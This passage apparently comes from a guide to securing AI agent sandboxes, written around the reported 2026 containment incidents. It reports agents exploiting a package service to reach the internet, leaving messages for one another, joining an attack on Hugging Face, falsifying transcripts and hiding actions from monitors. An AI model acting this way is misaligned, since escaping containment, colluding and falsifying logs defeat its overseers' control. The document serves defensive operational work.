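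For each permitted service, an operator should check what it can do, whose accounts it accepts, which other systems it can reach, and whether one agent can leave data there for another. Warning signs include uploads to a service that agents need only for downloads, and credentials that the operator did not issue. The operator can then limit the types of request, accept only the session's credential, or give each agent a separate copy of the service. An offline copy is safer still, but agents have to wait for someone to add any package it lacks.

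### The 2026 incidents and their costs

A permitted package service also played a central part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity evaluations in containers and controlled their network access separately. To let agents install software without contacting public websites, it gave them an internal service that downloaded packages for them. The service itself had internet access, and many workloads shared one credential for it. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the package service.

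Raftari points out that one service had become a source of software, a target for attack and a shared memory for the agents. Reviewing each tool separately can miss this overlap, so Raftari recommends testing what an agent's tools can reach together.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched took no part. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The counts are approximate because the three investigators had only six days at OpenAI, lacked records of some activity and relied heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable"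 to analyse the rest.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. It acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. A security alert followed on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. On 4 July, heavy agent activity made the package service unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, corrected the flaws it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day. The people who handled the outage had repaired the service but left the larger danger in place, because they had not understood that agents were using the service to communicate.

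OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The monitors were not running on these evaluations. The estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour.

The tasks themselves also gave agents a reason to try to get past the containment boundary. No model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An operator can reduce this incentive by checking that tasks are possible and letting agents report that they are stuck. If an agent repeatedly tries to reach new services after its task has stalled, that is a good reason to pause it.

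The response was expensive. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. The company did not restart its large training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Outside experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated the computing cost of the investigation at $4 million to $15 million. The total cost is unknown, and the delay to research may well have been the largest part of it.

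Some of the cost is ongoing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing as the model use it monitors, so an operator that spent $1 million a month on monitored model use would pay another $200,000 a month. Stronger protection in June would plausibly have been cheaper, but nobody has published what it would have cost.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgraded protection did not stop a research model from gaining limited internet access in September. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown. A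 working shutdown could have shortened the breach by more than two hours, and faster detection by 15 minutes at most.

This time OpenAI paused training for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline environments for training and evaluation. OpenAI had its own agents attack these defences. The agents again found ways out, which OpenAI says it closed before resuming training on 1 October.

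Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. An outside company had mistakenly left internet access open in an environment that was supposed to be closed, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic had been relying largely on that one setting. Since April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran. After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. It now asks partners to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed.

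### When isolation hides the agent

Strong isolation can also hide an agent's activity from the operator. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that its virtual machine appears as a single process in their security software. A lack of alerts may therefore mean only that the software cannot inspect activity inside the virtual machine.

The operator can check which monitoring tools record activity inside the sandbox by running a harmless test event there, such as opening a marked file. If none records it, the operator needs another source of evidence. Administrators collect event logs like Cowork's afterwards. If they do this every 15 minutes, an average of 7.5 minutes passes before anyone can see an event. That is soon enough for an investigation but too late to stop a leak that takes 40 seconds.

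Live records at the boundary are faster. A proxy can record each connection as the agent makes it, and the host can record changes to shared folders. These records show what enters and leaves the virtual machine but not which program inside was responsible. A sensor inside the machine would also identify the program, but an agent that took over the machine could switch the sensor off. Each sandbox would also need memory for its own sensor, so 100 MB sensors would take up 80 GB on a server with 800 microVMs.

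Anthropic accepted less isolation for Cowork's local MCP servers, which are programs that connect the agent to other tools, by moving them out of the virtual machine. It did this partly to make them easier to audit. Updates to the virtual machine had also broken them, and some needed to work with programs on the host. Administrators now decide which servers to allow, as they would with any other software. This is reasonable for a vetted server, but a flaw in one now threatens the user's computer directly.

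### Supervisors within the agent's reach

A supervisor can enforce rules and keep records only while it remains outside the agent's control. If both run in the same virtual machine, strengthening the isolation around that machine doesn't protect the supervisor, because the agent is inside it too.

Abdollahi and colleagues give the supervisor its own confidential virtual machine in Airlock, although this reduced network bandwidth by half or more in their prototype. The agent's machine has no network or storage device that it can use independently, so even an agent that controls its whole machine must send its requests through the supervisor. The supervisor keeps the credentials and uses them only for requests that the policy allows.

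Airlock's design depends on the hardware, the firmware and the supervisor's software, and a flaw in any of them could give the agent a way in. The design does not cover misuse of an authorised service, so Airlock alone would not have prevented the Cowork leak if its policy had permitted the API. It also does not guarantee that the service stays available.

Even without confidential hardware, most operators can improve on a shared machine by running the supervisor on the host or on another server and sending each log record to storage where entries can be added but not changed. To test the separation, the operator can give a harmless program full control of the sandbox and have it try to alter a rule and delete a record. In normal use, gaps in log entry numbers and rule changes that no administrator made are warning signs.

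Keeping a log out of the agent's reach protects it from later changes but doesn't make it accurate. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both findings could be true if METR and OpenAI's monitors used different records, but neither organisation has established whether they did. An operator should compare the agent's transcript with independent evidence, such as the network proxy's list of connections, and investigate any connection that appears in only one of them.

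Some evidence suggests that this problem can persist after a repair. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had corrected all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this.

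A supervisor can also fail to contain an agent even when it runs outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it. A persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command without protection. Operators should therefore limit what the supervisor can permit, as well as where it runs.

### When protection interrupts the service

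A protection that fails can make the whole product unusable. When Cowork's agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, users could not ask Claude what had gone wrong if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic has since moved the loop outside, so Claude can still answer them and help find the fault, while the virtual machine continues to confine the code the agent runs.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 daily sessions fail to start their virtual machine. If the whole agent runs inside the virtual machine, 100 sessions would have no agent. If only the agent's code runs there, those sessions would lose only the tasks that need to run code. The software would have to block those tasks until the virtual machine works again, because running the code directly on the user's computer would remove the main protection. Operators can test whether it does so by preventing the virtual machine from starting and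 then asking the agent to run a harmless command.

Stopping an agent can leave its work half done. If an agent charges a customer before reserving the goods, stopping it between the two steps leaves the customer charged with no goods reserved. If agents spend 3% of their time between such steps, stopping 1,000 of them at a random moment leaves about 30 incomplete orders. This shows up as a growing number of records that stay in an intermediate state longer than usual.

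If one database holds both records, the operator can group the steps into a transaction so that the database saves both changes or neither. This isn't possible when an outside company handles the payment, but the agent can attach a unique number to each payment request so that repeating the request doesn't charge the customer twice. A separate program can finish or refund incomplete orders. It should use fixed rules and have its own credentials, because the operator may have revoked the agent's.

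Restarting many agents at once can cause a second outage. If a cluster can start ten sandboxes a second and 1,000 stopped agents each request one, the last agent waits 100 seconds. If agents still waiting after 30 seconds send another request without cancelling the first, they add 700 duplicates to the queue. Agents that do start may then overload something else they share, such as the package service that failed under heavy agent activity at OpenAI.

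The operator can restart the agents in batches and cancel abandoned requests. Starting 100 agents every 15 seconds would take about two and a half minutes but leave a third of the start-up capacity for new users. If the number of start requests per task rises, agents are retrying faster than the cluster can recover.

False alarms interrupt long tasks most often. If a monitor wrongly pauses 0.1% of actions, about 10% of 100-action tasks will pause at least once, compared with 63% of 1,000-action tasks. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops, so operators that build on the API need to save progress regularly.

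A faulty rule can stop a large part of a fleet within minutes. If a new rule wrongly flags 5% of 10,000 agents and each termination costs $1,000, the mistake costs $500,000. Testing the rule on 100 agents first would probably reveal the mistake for about $5,000. A sudden rise in alarms just after a rule change suggests that the rule is at fault if the alarms have no destination or package in common.

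The operator can also limit automatic terminations, for instance to 50 in ten minutes. Letting agents flagged after that limit continue would be dangerous, since about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Pausing them is safer and keeps their work in memory while a person decides whether the alarm is real.

Operators also need to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity behind a highest-priority alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This keeps the activity from continuing indefinitely because nobody has resolved the alert. But an agent that acts every two seconds can complete 900 actions in 30 minutes, so irreversible actions still need a check beforehand.

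### Exceptions that outlive their reason

Operators sometimes weaken a protection to meet a performance target. For example, a team might let one busy workload bypass the network proxy until after a product launch. The service runs well after the launch, so nobody has a reason to complain and the bypass remains. If teams grant five such exceptions a month and never withdraw them, 60 are in force after a year, whereas a 30-day limit would keep the number at about five.

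Several small changes can combine into a large security gap. For example, a bypass that was safe when an agent had only public data becomes unsafe when another team gives that agent access to customer records, and neither team may know about the other's change. OpenAI warns that seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks often weaken security by accident, so it recommends testing the protections continuously.

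Some exceptions are justified but need extra protection. OpenAI had to switch off its usual safeguards during the cybersecurity evaluations to measure what the models could do, which made isolation far more important. It later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in these evaluations could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production software and instructions.

Dismissing a warning can also act as an exception. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

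An operator can find forgotten exceptions by comparing each workload's actual settings with those its risk tier requires. Every difference should have an owner, a reason, a measured performance gain and an expiry date. The normal setting should return automatically on that date unless the owner measures the gain again and renews the exception. To avoid causing an outage, the operator can restore the protection for a small share of traffic a week before the expiry date. If the service still meets its target, perhaps because a warm pool has made it faster, the exception is no longer needed.

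### An acceptance checklist

In a commentary for SC Media, the chief executive of Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, argues that an agent should have to pass tests of its controls before deployment and again before gaining new powers. The chief executive has a commercial interest, but the 2026 incidents support the advice. The checklist below gives an operator specific results to look for.

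| Requirement | Test | Accept if |
|---|---|---|
| The service meets its targets with protection on | run realistic tasks at peak load with every layer and monitor active | response times and completed tasks both meet their targets |
| Someone has reviewed every permitted service | list its functions, accounts, onward connections and shared storage, then try a harmless forbidden request | the request fails, and the service has a named owner |
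| Logs are outside the agent's reach | give a test program full control of the sandbox and have it try to change the logs | the records survive and match the network proxy's |
| The system behaves safely when a component fails | switch off the virtual machine, proxy, monitor and log storage one at a time | high-consequence actions stop, and no code runs without protection |
| Staff have rehearsed stopping and recovery | stop a group of test agents, disable the main stop mechanism and try again, then restart the agents in batches | a second method works, and staff find and repair all unfinished transactions |
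| Every exception has an end date | compare actual settings with the required ones | each difference has an owner, a reason and a date that has not passed |

The rehearsal should include the decision to restart. OpenAI is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The person who approves a restart should have evidence that the team has found and removed the cause, not just that the service works. OpenAI learned this when its agents regained internet access a day after the evaluations resumed.

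If agents have advanced hacking abilities, the operator should also test the sandbox with the model that will run in it. Anthropic asks evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, with no internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Evaluators should tell the model to stop and report if it escapes. One failed escape attempt is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure when the service will run thousands of agents, so Anthropic recommends testing at length.

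A deployment that fails one requirement may still be able to start if the agent is given less access. If the agent can reach the logs, for example, the operator could limit it to public data and a sandbox with no network until the operator has moved the logs. If the stop mechanism fails, the operator should repair it before running any agent that could cause serious harm.
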